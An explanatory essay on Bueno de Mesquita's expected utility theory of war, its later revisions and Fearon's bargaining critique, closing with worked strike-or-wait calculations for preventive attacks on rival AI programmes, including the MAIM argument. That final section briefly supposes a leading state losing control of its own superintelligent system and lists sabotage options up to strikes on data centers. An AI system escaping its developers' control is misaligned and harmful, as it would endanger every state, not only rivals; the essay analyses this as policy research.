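# Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility theory of war and its application to AI-enabled conflict

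## The War Trap, 1981: the decision for war as a calculation

The central claim of Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility theory of war is that a leader starts a war only if he expects to gain from it. Bueno de Mesquita published an early version, *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict*, in 1980 while at the University of Rochester, and his book *The War Trap* followed in 1981. The book was unusual because it gave a formula for testing this obvious-sounding claim. Anyone could use public statistics on power, distance and alliances to compute whether one state stood to gain from attacking another in a given year, and then check the answer against the historical record.

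Since 2025, analysts have similarly asked whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme rather than let the rival pull ahead. They use the theory's general logic or the bargaining models that came after it. No published study appears to apply the 1981 equations to the AI race.

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10 has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. Expected utility theory's rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, philosophers treat this rule as advice on how people should choose, while economists often use it to describe how people do choose. Bueno de Mesquita used it descriptively, as economists often do. In *The Contribution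 of Expected Utility Theory to the Study of International Conflict* (1989), he wrote that writers on war from Thucydides to Morgenthau had all described leaders pursuing gain for themselves and their nations, and that research on markets starts from the same premise.

In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to attack. In either case, the initiator is the state that first uses or threatens force.

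### Five assumptions

*Revisiting Thailand's Aggression Against Cambodia, 1953–1962* (Bunyavejchewin, 2015) and *Understanding Russian Aggression Towards Georgia* (Langlois) both restate the five assumptions of *The War Trap* before applying its formula to a case.

The War Trap assumes that one strong leader makes the decision for war. Bueno de Mesquita thought other theorists were wrong to treat states as the actors, because this hid how differently individual leaders take risks.

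The theory assumes that this leader is rational, but only in the sense that he ranks outcomes consistently and picks the act with the highest expected utility. The assumption leaves no room for war by accident, but it puts no limit on the leader's goals. Bueno de Mesquita wrote that "most normal people are rational, but some rational people are not normal," and he counted Hitler among the rational.

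Leaders also differ in their attitude to risk, meaning how willing they are to take a gamble over a sure thing of equal expected value. A cautious leader needs a larger expected gain before he will fight, so he should meet the conditions for war less often than a bold one.

The fourth assumption is that a leader cannot be sure what third-party states will do once a war starts. Bueno de Mesquita distinguished this uncertainty from risk, where a leader knows the odds.

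Finally, Bueno de Mesquita followed the economist Kenneth Boulding in arguing that a state's power declines with distance. A distant campaign strains the chain of command, lowers morale, provokes opposition at home and weakens soldiers and equipment.

### Building the formula

The possible attacker is i and the defender is j. The formula uses the attacker's chance of winning, P, and a measure of what winning would be worth.

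Each state has a capability score based on its share of the world's military, industrial and demographic resources, reduced for the distance to the battlefield. P is the attacker's score divided by the sum of both scores. If the attacker scores 12 and the defender 8, P is 12/20, or 0.6. If the same attacker had to cross an ocean and lost half its strength on the way, P would be 6/14, or 0.43.

Worth is harder to measure, and Bueno de Mesquita's solution was ingenious. He supposed that the winner of a war gets to rewrite the loser's foreign policy. The prize is then the gap between the policies that the attacker wants and the policies that the defender has. To put a number on that gap he used alliance similarity, a correlation from −1 to 1 between two states' sets of military alliances. States with the same partners presumably want similar things from the world. The attacker's value for its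 own policies, Uii, is 1 by definition. Its value for the defender's policies, Uij, is their alliance similarity. Victory brings the attacker Uii − Uij, and defeat costs it the same amount, because the defender then rewrites the attacker's policies. The two-state term is therefore:

P(Uii − Uij) + (1 − P)(Uij − Uii)

With P = 0.6 and Uij = −0.2, this gives 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.2 = +0.24.

The term simplifies to (2P − 1)(Uii − Uij). Since Uij is never above 1, the second bracket is never negative, so the term's sign depends only on whether P is above one half. Hostility raises the stakes but cannot make war worthwhile for a state that is more likely to lose. The defender's term is the attacker's with the sign reversed, so a war between two isolated states is a zero-sum game that only the stronger has reason to start.

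The formula also includes the change the attacker expects if peace holds. The attacker may expect the defender's policies to move closer to its own or further away, and the formula weights this change by the chances of winning and losing. Suppose the attacker expects Uij to fall from −0.2 to −0.6. The gap grows by 0.4, and the extra term is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.08. The expected decline in relations therefore raises the expected utility of fighting now.

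In Bunyavejchewin's statement of the equation, though, only the policies change, and P stays at its present value. Under the 1981 formula, expecting a rival to become more hostile therefore strengthens a leader's case for war, but expecting it to become more powerful does not. If the defender's capability were about to rise from 8 to 18, the attacker's chance of winning would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and war would no longer be profitable, yet today's score would be the same. The formula thus has no term for an expected loss of relative power, which is the usual motive for a preventive attack. It also has no term for the advantage of striking first, which drives preemptive attacks, because P does not depend on who moves first. In his review of the book, *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984), R. Harrison Wagner also saw serious problems in interpreting how the expected changes enter the calculation.

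Then there is everybody else. For each third state k, the attacker asks how much k's help would matter and which side k prefers. Let Pik be the attacker's chance of winning if k joins it, and Pjk its chance of losing if k joins the defender. If k has a capability of 10, Pik = 22/30 = 0.733 and Pjk = 18/30 = 0.6. The attacker wins 73% of the time with k beside it and 40% of the time with k against it, so k's choice is worth 0.333 to it. The formula multiplies that swing by k's lean, which is how much closer k stands to the attacker than to the defender:

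(Pik + Pjk − 1)(Uiki − Uikj)

If k leans to the defender by 0.9, its contribution is 0.333 × (−0.9) = −0.30. The attacker adds up these terms for every state that might matter, along with any changes it expects in their loyalties. This example has only one such state, and the total is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06. The theory predicts no attack, even though the attacker is 50 percent stronger than its target.

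The table sets out this case and some variations on it.

| Situation | Two-state term | Expected change | Third state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 attacks 8, nobody else involved | +0.24 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 12 attacks 8, third state leans to the defender by 0.9 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| The same, but the attacker expects Uij to fall to −0.6 | +0.24 | +0.08 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 8 attacks 12, third state leans to the attacker by 0.9 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.06 |

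These totals apply to a leader who feels sure how third states will align. For leaders who are unsure, or who strongly seek or avoid risk, the 1981 book gives separate rules instead of a single adjusted formula. Bueno de Mesquita reworked that part in 1985.

### A necessary condition

A total above zero means that war is a rational option, but leaders may still choose not to attack. Bueno de Mesquita claimed that positive expected utility is a necessary but not sufficient condition for starting a war, so leaders without it should not start one.

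States meet the condition far more often than they go to war. In any pair of unequal states with no outsiders involved, the stronger one always meets it. *War*, an essay about the book on the blog Entropic Thoughts, puts the chance of a negative score for a random pair of countries at 68%. If that is right, close to a third of pairs meet the condition at any time, and hardly any of them are fighting.

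The dispute between Thailand and Cambodia over the Preah Vihear temple from 1953 to 1962 shows the same thing on a small scale. Bunyavejchewin computed Thailand's score for each year with EUGene, a program that Bennett and Stam document in an appendix to *The Behavioral Origins of War*. All ten scores are positive, and he concludes that Thailand's military rulers, whom many had called irrational, acted rationally. But in his data Thailand started disputes only in 1953, 1958 and 1962. Its score was about 3.2 in 1955, 1956 and 1957, when it started no disputes, and only 0.44 in 1953, when it occupied the temple. The positive scores are consistent with Thailand's decisions to start disputes, but their size does not predict when it did so.

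The episode also shows how much can depend on third parties. The two-state term can never exceed 2, so a score above 3 must include the other terms. In June 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple to Cambodia, and Thailand reinforced its troops around the site. Thailand's rulers had assumed that their American allies would ignore the move, but Washington pressed them to withdraw, and they did. Bunyavejchewin treats this as a bad forecast by rational men. That is reasonable under the theory, but it makes it very hard to prove that anyone acted irrationally.

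### Alliances that weaken and allies that fight

Some of the formula's implications are unsurprising. Neighbours fight more often than distant states because power declines with distance, and only very strong states fight far from home. Other implications go against common sense, and Bueno de Mesquita emphasized these.

Bueno de Mesquita showed in the 1980 article that a weak state without allies cannot rationally attack a stronger state without allies, but may be able to attack a stronger state that expects help from allies. When neither state has allies, outsiders have no reason to favour either side, so the third-party term is zero and only the two states' own power matters. An alliance can make the stronger state more vulnerable because it also distances that state from its allies' enemies. In the last row of the table, a state of strength 12 faces a neighbour of strength 8, whose score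 for attacking is −0.24 while the onlooker is neutral. If the stronger state then signs a pact that pushes the onlooker 0.9 towards the neighbour, the score rises to +0.06, enough to make an attack rational. Entropic Thoughts gives the book's own example, the Crimean War, in which the outside powers fought less for Turkey than against Russia.

In the theory, therefore, an alliance treaty has no force of its own. An outsider joins a war if it expects to gain, whether or not it has signed a treaty. Two enemies can end up on the same side if both dislike a third state enough. A great power's threat to defend a small one is credible only if the great power would itself gain from fighting the attacker.

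The theory's oddest prediction is that serious conflict is more likely between very close allies than between enemies. Entropic Thoughts attributes this to expected changes in their relations. Close allies agree on nearly everything, so any change is likely to be for the worse, and the stronger ally may step in to stop it. Enemies already disagree on nearly everything, so they have little agreement left to protect. The Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 fit this pattern.

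This explanation is incomplete, however. Adding the expected-change term to the two-state term gives (2P − 1) times the *future* policy gap, which will usually still be wider between enemies than between allies who have begun to drift apart. The arithmetic suggests another reason. Close allies have nearly the same partners, so any outsider is about equally close to both, and its lean is close to zero. A strong state that attacks its own ally can therefore expect nobody to help the victim, while one that attacks an enemy has to account for help from the enemy's friends. Later tests with more control variables cast doubt on whether allies fight each other more often.

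The formula also implies that a defender with a very negative score should give in to the attacker's demands. If its score is only slightly below zero, it may well resist, since it can hope to concede less by showing the attacker that it is stronger than it looks.

### The 1981 test

Bueno de Mesquita tested the theory by computing scores for the two sides in past conflicts and comparing initiators with the rest. His 1980 article covered serious international threats, military interventions, interstate wars and 17 known attempts at deterrence, and reported "very substantial support" for the theory.

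According to Entropic Thoughts, the book puts the probability of a positive score at 0.76 for initiators and 0.14 for non-initiators, a large difference for such crude measurements. The essay also says that the initiator is the state with positive utility 85% of the time, but this figure is the blogger's own. It comes from dividing 0.76 by 0.14 to get odds of about 5.4 to 1, assuming that either side was equally likely to have started the war. Even taken at face value, the 85% applies only to identifying the attacker when two states have fought, and doesn't help predict which of the thousands of peaceful pairs will fight next.

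The 0.76 is also awkward for the theory because a necessary condition should have no exceptions, and on these figures about a quarter of initiators attacked without a positive score. Measurement error could account for some of them, since alliance similarity is a rough measure of what leaders want. Wagner's *War and Expected-Utility Theory* notes a related weakness, which is that the reported utilities in ten cases are so small that they round to zero. Because the test depends on whether the score is positive or negative, a slight change in the data could change how these cases are classified.

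Single-case applications add less than they seem to. Langlois tested whether Russia had a positive expected utility for its 2008 war with Georgia. The alliance data stopped in 2000, so he measured similarity from agreements registered with the United Nations, and he left out third states. Similarity was −1.0 for 1998 to 2006 and −0.42 for 2007 and 2008, giving expected utilities of 1.962 and 1.393. Both are positive, as the theory requires. But his figures imply that P was about 0.99, which makes the two-state term positive unless the two countries' treaties match perfectly, so the hypothesis could hardly have failed. Expected utility also fell just before the war began.

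### What goes into the numbers

Every term in the formula represents the initiator's own estimate of the odds, the rival's intentions or the loyalties of others. But the data come from statistical yearbooks, lists of treaties and tables of distance (the 1980 article cites a US Navy publication on distances between ports and an airline guide), none of which measure perceptions. A leader who badly misjudges his rival's army therefore gets the same score as one who judges it correctly. Testing the theory this way assumes that leaders' beliefs roughly follow the public record.

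The policy measure leaves out anything that alliances do not reflect. Two states can quarrel over a border, a waterway or a technology while keeping identical sets of partners. Under the formula, they would then have almost nothing to fight over. Bueno de Mesquita knew the measure was narrow and, as Langlois reports, hoped smaller studies would bring in economic ties and other political agreements.

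The capability index measures industrial-age power through indicators such as population, metal production, fuel consumption and military spending, each as a share of the world total. It does not measure computing power, or the chips, data and researchers behind an advanced AI system. A country that doubled its stock of AI chips would raise its score only through the electricity the chips used and whatever its armed forces spent on them.

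## Revisions, tests and the bargaining critique, 1984 to 2003

Wagner's 1984 review, *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, made two objections. He argued that the theory does not follow from its assumptions, so a leader could maximize expected utility without behaving as *The War Trap* predicts. He also argued that the version Bueno de Mesquita actually tested looks more like a different theory that Bueno de Mesquita claimed to have discredited.

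The formula could pass a test even if the theory behind it were wrong. Only the stronger of two isolated states can have a positive score, so a finding that initiators usually had positive scores could simply mean that strong states attack weak ones, for whatever reason.

In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita also answered another pair of critics, Majeski and Sylvan. In *A Critique of "A Critique of The War Trap"*, he applied the philosopher Imre Lakatos's criteria for comparing rival theories and argued that his own theory explained international conflict better than any widely tested alternative. Even if it did, its conclusions might not follow from its premises. He revised the model in 1985.

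### Bending the utility curve

Bueno de Mesquita's *The War Trap Revisited* (1985) built risk attitude into the model by curving the utility function, whereas the 1981 book had used separate rules. Suppose a state holds half of a disputed territory and has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and ignore the costs of fighting. If holding all the territory is worth 1 and holding none is worth 0, the war is worth 0.5. A leader who values territory in proportion to its size also values his present half at 0.5, so he is indifferent. A risk-averse leader has a concave utility function. If he values a share x at √x, his half is worth 0.71 and he prefers peace. A risk-seeking leader has a convex utility function. If he values the share at x², his half is worth only 0.25 and he prefers to fight.

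Curved utilities also made the theory much less zero-sum, because two bold leaders can both prefer war to an even split, and two cautious ones can both prefer the split.

The revision also removed a tendency to compare one leader's utilities with another's. Standard utility theory does not allow this, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. A score of 0.4 for one leader and 0.2 for another does not mean the first wants war twice as much.

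Bueno de Mesquita could not test nineteenth-century leaders' risk attitudes by asking them to choose between lotteries, so he inferred them from alliances. He estimated how vulnerable a state was under its actual alliances, and compared this with the safest and the most dangerous sets of alliances it could have had. The scores run from −1 for the safest set, which counts as risk-averse, to 1 for the most dangerous, which counts as risk-acceptant because the leader has presumably given up security to get something else. If a state's vulnerability would be 10 under the safest alliances and 50 under the most dangerous, and is actually 20, its score is −0.5.

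One problem is that a state may have dangerous alliances because no better ally will accept it. In that case, the measure rates the state as bold when it only lacks options.

Barry O'Neill raised a more basic objection in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998). A utility curve can only be concave or convex relative to a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, such as dollars. He gives the example of an investor who puts away $10,000 for ten years and whose utility for the interest rate i is i to the power 3/2. She is risk-seeking when outcomes are measured in interest rates, but the same preferences make her risk-averse over the money she ends up with, at least for rates above about 6%, and neither description is more correct than the other. Most foreign policy goals have no natural scale. There is no obvious reason to treat a rise in alliance similarity from 0.1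 to 0.3 as equal to a rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so any claim about the curve's shape partly reflects the choice of scale.

### War compared with doing nothing

In the 1981 theory, a leader considers whether he can expect to gain from war. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's *Reason and War* (1986) added an estimate of what he can expect from leaving the other state's policies alone, which he compares with what he expects from war.

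This can change the decision in either direction. If a challenge is worth +0.06 but doing nothing is worth +0.10, a leader should do nothing. If a challenge is worth −0.1 but doing nothing is worth −0.3 because he expects relations to go badly, he should challenge despite the expected loss. The 1981 term for expected policy changes could not measure the value of doing nothing, because it depended on the chances of winning and losing a war, which should not matter to a leader who stays at peace.

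The 1986 model also replaced the yes-or-no threshold with probabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman assumed that the more a leader expects to gain, the more likely he is to escalate, and they derived the chances of war, intervention, violence and peace from that. For example, if one side escalates with probability 0.6 and the other, independently, with probability 0.5, there is a 30% chance that both escalate, a 50% chance that only one does, and a 20% chance that neither does. On European disputes from 1816 to 1970, the new model was significantly better than the old one at separating violent disputes from non-violent ones, and wars from lesser violence.

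### The game in *War and Reason*

Even in 1986, the theory modeled each leader's calculations about a rival but included little of the rival's own reasoning. In *War and Reason* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman modeled the two states as players in the "international interaction game", in which each state has to anticipate the other's moves.

Michael Gilligan's review of *War and Reason* describes the moves in the book's game. Chance decides which state, called A, moves first. Each state can then make a demand. A state that receives a demand can give way or make a counter-demand, and once both have made demands, either may use force. The game has eight possible outcomes because they differ by which state gives way and which strikes first.

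| What the states do | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither makes a demand | Status quo |
| One makes a demand and the other gives way | Acquiescence, by A or by B |
| Both make demands and neither uses force | Negotiation |
| Both make demands, one uses force and the other does not fight back | Capitulation, by A or by B |
| Both make demands and both use force | War, begun by A or by B |

In the game's realpolitik variant, leaders choose their demands considering only the other state. In its domestic variant, domestic politics determines a leader's demands before the game begins.

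Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman assumed that negotiation and war bring the same expected benefits before costs are subtracted. War costs more, so both sides should always prefer to negotiate. In the game, war often results from doubt about the other side. A state that cannot tell whether it faces a "dove" or a "hawk" may attack to avoid being attacked first. Unlike the 1981 formula, the game therefore allows for preemptive attacks.

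Gilligan doubted that negotiation is always better than war. He argued that a weak state may hope to gain more from a sudden attack than from talks, especially if it doubts its opponent's resolve, and cited the Confederate attack on Fort Sumter and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. He was even more doubtful of the assumption that using force harms a leader more at home the more likely he is to win. The case of Argentina's rulers in the Falklands conflict suggests the reverse, that voters and rivals punish a government for starting a war against a stronger state.

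This matters for the book's explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman held that war is politically damaging for democratic leaders, so two democracies do not expect each other to attack and have no reason to strike first. Gilligan liked the part about expectations but saw no reason why war should do more political damage to a stable democracy than to a shaky dictatorship. He also complained that the book has "domestic" in its subtitle but treats domestic politics as little more than an extra penalty.

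### From 707 dyad-years to the whole world

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman tested the game on 707 dyad-years (pairs of states observed for one year) from Europe between 1816 and 1970. The domestic variant did much better than the realpolitik variant, which they rejected. Gilligan thought they rejected it too soon, because most of the tests related just two variables at a time. If a third factor, such as a shared border, affects both the prediction and the outcome, such a test can find a false relationship or miss a real one.

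Still, most game theorists working on war published no tests. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Stephen Walt complained that recent formal work on security had produced few new hypotheses and little careful testing.

D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam then tested the domestic variant on the whole international system from 1816 to 1984. They kept the original methods in *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (2000). In *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000), they added control variables and used a regression that estimates the odds of several outcomes at once. In both papers, the game's predictions correlate with what states did among "politically relevant" pairs, usually neighbours and pairs that include a major power. The relationship is less clear among all pairs of states, where the key predictions are associated with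 a smaller increase in the odds of conflict.

I would not conclude much from the weaker result alone, since most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight over and no means to fight. But a theory that works better after someone removes those pairs depends on that person's knowledge of which states might plausibly fight.

Bennett and Stam's 2003 book, *The Behavioral Origins of War*, set a harder test by putting variables from many theories into the same analysis. The political scientist Phil Arena discusses the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Other variables outperformed those from the game. The game predicted behaviour reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the game predicted war than when it did not.

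Bennett and Stam concluded that the game assumes distinctly Western preferences. Arena objected that this follows only if leaders everywhere are playing that game. He pointed out that the two regions where the game fails have had fewer than half as many interstate wars as Europe but a roughly similar number of civil wars. He suggested that leaders there may worry more about rebels than about neighbours, whereas in the game each state is a single actor and civil war is impossible. His explanation seems more plausible to me than the cultural one, partly because much of the Americas is Western, but he offers it as a hypothesis, and it would need its own test.

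### Rising and declining states

Woosang Kim and James Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) models a case missing from the 1981 formula, in which a state fights because it is losing power relative to a rival. In the model, a power transition runs from time −1 to time 1, and the rising state overtakes the declining one at time 0. War breaks out only if both states are willing to fight.

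When the rising state makes a demand, the declining state can fight or give way. If it fights, it suffers the losses of war, but it can expect the terms that its present strength would win, and it keeps them for the rest of the transition. If it gives way, it will face further demands, and each concession will match what the rising state could by then have won in a war.

*War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, works through the algebra. For a declining state that is neutral towards risk, it comes down to resisting at time t as long as

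γ(1 − t)²/12 > C

where γ is the speed at which the rising state gains and C is the cost of war. With γ = 0.6 and C = 0.05, the declining state resists until t = 0, the moment of equal power. If war costs only a quarter as much, it holds out until t = 0.5. If war costs 0.05 but γ is only 0.3, it starts giving way at about t = −0.41. Cheap wars and rapid decline both make a declining state readier to fight.

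The rising state has a good reason to wait, because it will eventually get its way without a war. It fights early only if it gets little enough while it waits. Suppose again that γ = 0.6 and C = 0.05, and that the rising state considers war at the start. Fighting is worth 0.75 to it over the whole transition. Waiting is worth 0.55 from the moment of equal power onwards, plus whatever it gets before then. If it controls 10% of the disputed territory, waiting is worth 0.65 in total, so it attacks and the declining state fights back. If it controls 30%, waiting is worth 0.85 and there is no war.

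Kim and Morrow found that, for typical values, a rising state is more willing to fight if it accepts risk, dislikes the status quo, expects war to do it little damage and is growing slowly. Fast growth makes a state less willing to fight because it has more to gain by waiting.

The model's conclusions about the declining state's attitude to risk are less secure. With one reasonable utility function, risk aversion near the neutral point makes the state give way sooner. With the function that Kim and Morrow chose, risk aversion makes it hold out longer. According to the lecture notes, there is no decisive reason to prefer either function, which makes this a practical example of O'Neill's problem.

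Kim and Morrow's statistical analysis indicated that measures of a state's capabilities have to include its allies' support. A declining state tends to look for allies, so its rival may not overtake it in total capabilities until after passing it in domestic resources. Kim and Morrow also disputed the idea that the moment of overtaking is especially dangerous. In their model, a predictable shift has the same effect on demands whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities.

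They did not think power shifts directly cause great wars either, since no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, shifts cause small wars, some of which spread when other powers intervene. The First World War began with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland.

### Why not make a deal?

All of this work explained war by what leaders expect to gain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that expected gain cannot explain war by itself, because war destroys things that both sides value. Both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war produced.

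Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This is the bargaining range, an idea Fearon credits to a 1985 article by Morrow. Its width is the sum of the damage to both sides, so it exists however lopsided the odds are.

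The argument rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, the states do not enjoy risk, and the disputed good is divisible. Fearon thought that states could usually get round indivisibility with money, concessions on other issues or even lotteries, which Mafia families have used to allocate construction contracts.

The assumption about risk matters for the 1985 revision. If two leaders each value a share x of the territory at x², have an even chance of winning a war, and lose 0.1 in utility by fighting, each will insist on at least 63% of the territory, so no deal is possible. In this case, expected gain is enough to produce war. But Fearon compared such leaders to compulsive gamblers and doubted that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

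For everyone else, something has to stop the two sides from finding or keeping a deal. Fearon proposed two main answers.

One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A wants at least 0.7 of the territory and B wants at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Each gains from seeming stronger than it is, so neither can simply believe what the other says about its strength. Sometimes a state hides its strength instead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held Japan's army in contempt, and Fearon's notes cite a historian's suggestion that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this. Japan's British allies judged its army more accurately.

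The other answer is a commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon argued that this problem, rather than the growth of a rival's power as such, causes preventive war. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.1 next year. If A fights now, it expects 0.6 of the territory's value in each year, less a single cost of 0.1, or 1.1 in total. If A waits, war next year will gain it nothing after costs, so B will not need to leave it anything. Even if B hands over the whole territory this year, A gets only 1. If B could also bind itself to leave A 0.2 next year, A would get 1.2 and B 0.8, and both would do better than in a war. But no court or world government can hold B to that promise.

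Kim and Morrow's declining state is in much the same position, because their model assumes that the rising state will keep making demands. Fearon also traced preemptive attacks and some wars over strategic territory to commitment problems. Powell (2006) argued that all of these commitment problems share the same basic mechanism.

Fearon's conditions do not predict when war will happen. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argued that they are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

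The 1981 calculation still has a more modest use after this. It is better at identifying which states will make demands than which will go to war. If A holds 0.3 of the territory and war is worth 0.5 to it, A can credibly threaten to fight, and B should give up about 0.2 to avoid war. If A already holds 0.55, it has no credible threat. Concessions like B's would explain why so many pairs of states with a positive score remain at peace, since a state that gets what it wants by threatening has no need to attack.

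Bueno de Mesquita's claim that positive expected utility is *necessary* for war also holds, but only if leaders compare war with the peace they expect in the future. In the two-year example, A would attack even if it held the entire territory today.

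## Preventive strikes on a rival's AI: analyses and events of 2025 and 2026

Most recent arguments about attacking a rival's AI have the same structure as that two-year example, in which a state that expects to fall behind compares the value of striking now with the value of waiting. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) surveys earlier research from Thomas Schelling's 1960 work to recent models of AI competition, but even this survey omits the 1981 formula.

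The breakthrough analysts worry about is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Some worry more about superintelligence, which would surpass people at everything that matters strategically.

### Strike now or wait

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war today. The disputed prize is worth 1, and a war would cost the state 0.15. There is a probability q that its rival's AI breakthrough will shift the balance of power, which would reduce the state's chance of winning to 0.2. The state gives the present a weight of 0.2 and the future a weight of 0.8.

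A war now settles the matter for both periods and is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If the state waits, the most its rival can do to buy it off is to hand over the whole prize today, which is worth 0.2. After that the state can expect only what it could get by fighting, which is 0.05 if power has shifted and 0.35 if it hasn't. Waiting is therefore worth

0.2 + 0.8(0.05q + 0.35(1 − q)) = 0.48 − 0.24q

The state attacks if q is above about 0.54, even though its rival would concede everything today. This is Fearon's commitment problem again.

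The result depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 0.4, attacking is worth only 0.1. If the state can give way later without a fight, its worst future is worth 0, and today's concessions alone are worth 0.2, so it never attacks. The same is true for any cost above 0.3. But if giving way would end the regime, and the state would fight even a hopeless war to prevent that, its future after the shift is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and it attacks if q is above 0.75.

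The calculation so far assumes that war removes the danger permanently, but in practice a rival can rebuild its data centers. Suppose the breakthrough is certain to happen and to shift power, and a strike only delays it for half of the future. The state gets 0.5 for the present and for that half, and 0.05 for the rest. After subtracting 0.15 for the losses of war, the strike is worth 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.17, while waiting is worth 0.24. The delay would have to cover about 70% of the future to justify a war. If covert sabotage achieved the same half-future delay with a loss of only 0.05, however, it would be worth 0.27, and the state would choose sabotage over waiting.

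| Case | Value of striking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.48 − 0.24q | Attacks if q > 0.54 |
| War costs 0.4, state can give way later | 0.10 | 0.28 − 0.08q | Never attacks |
| War costs 0.4, state must fight later | 0.10 | 0.28 − 0.24q | Attacks if q > 0.75 |
| Shift certain, war costs 0.15 and buys half the future | 0.17 | 0.24 | Waits |
| Shift certain, sabotage costs 0.05 and buys half the future | 0.27 | 0.24 | Sabotages |

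### The case for MAIM

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They called this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In the terms used above, they think that q is high and that a state that gives way later may not survive.

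The strongest version of their case starts with AI that automates AI research. They think this could compress a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. The leader could then build weapons and industry that its rivals cannot match. It might also lose control of its own system, which would harm its rivals too, so they have reason to fear even a leader with good intentions. The leader could not credibly promise restraint either. Rivals would therefore begin with cyberattacks on its data centers and move to physical strikes if those failed. A state that foresees this response should not try to gain such a lead.

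AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate after it, whereas under MAIM a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The state therefore has to know when to act, but it is difficult to judge a rival's AI from outside.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy splits the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the potential attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, would take action that sets US AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would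 then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

Strictly, the 25% is the chance that Chinese attacks delay AI development by at least six months and the United States backs down. It is not the chance of a war or a missile strike, since a cyberattack that delayed US developers by six months would count. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his second claim already includes that delay, and the first two claims multiply to 42%. The other 17% is the chance that the attacks work and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. The figures also don't clearly account for deterrence that succeeds before China has to attack, which is what MAIM's supporters hope for.

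These estimates are one analyst's judgments. Their product falls to 15% if each is ten percentage points lower and rises to 39% if each is ten points higher.

Delaney lists possible attacks, from cyberattacks through covert sabotage, the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear detonations high above the United States. He thinks they become much less likely as the list goes on. This fits the last two rows of the table, where an attack that gains only a short delay is worthwhile only if the attacker loses little by it.

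He also gives two reasons why China might do nothing. It may expect to copy US advances quickly enough to prevent a large lead, and it has no obvious moment to act, because a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

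### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and consider how they apply to AGI. They judge the risk to be low in absolute terms, but think it is higher for a state that wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than for a state that wants to stop a rival from getting one.

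The strike-or-wait calculation gives the same ranking, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. Suppose a state that already has AGI would win a war with probability 0.8 today and 0.5 once its rival catches up. With the other numbers unchanged, striking is worth 0.65 and waiting is worth 0.72 − 0.24q, so the state attacks if q is above about 0.29, compared with 0.54 for the state without AGI. Both states would see their probability of winning fall by 0.3, but the rival has less to offer a state that could already take most of the prize by force. The state with AGI can also be more certain of what it is about to lose, because it has seen what the technology can do.

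The example assumes that AGI makes a war easier to win, which is doubtful when the other side has nuclear weapons.

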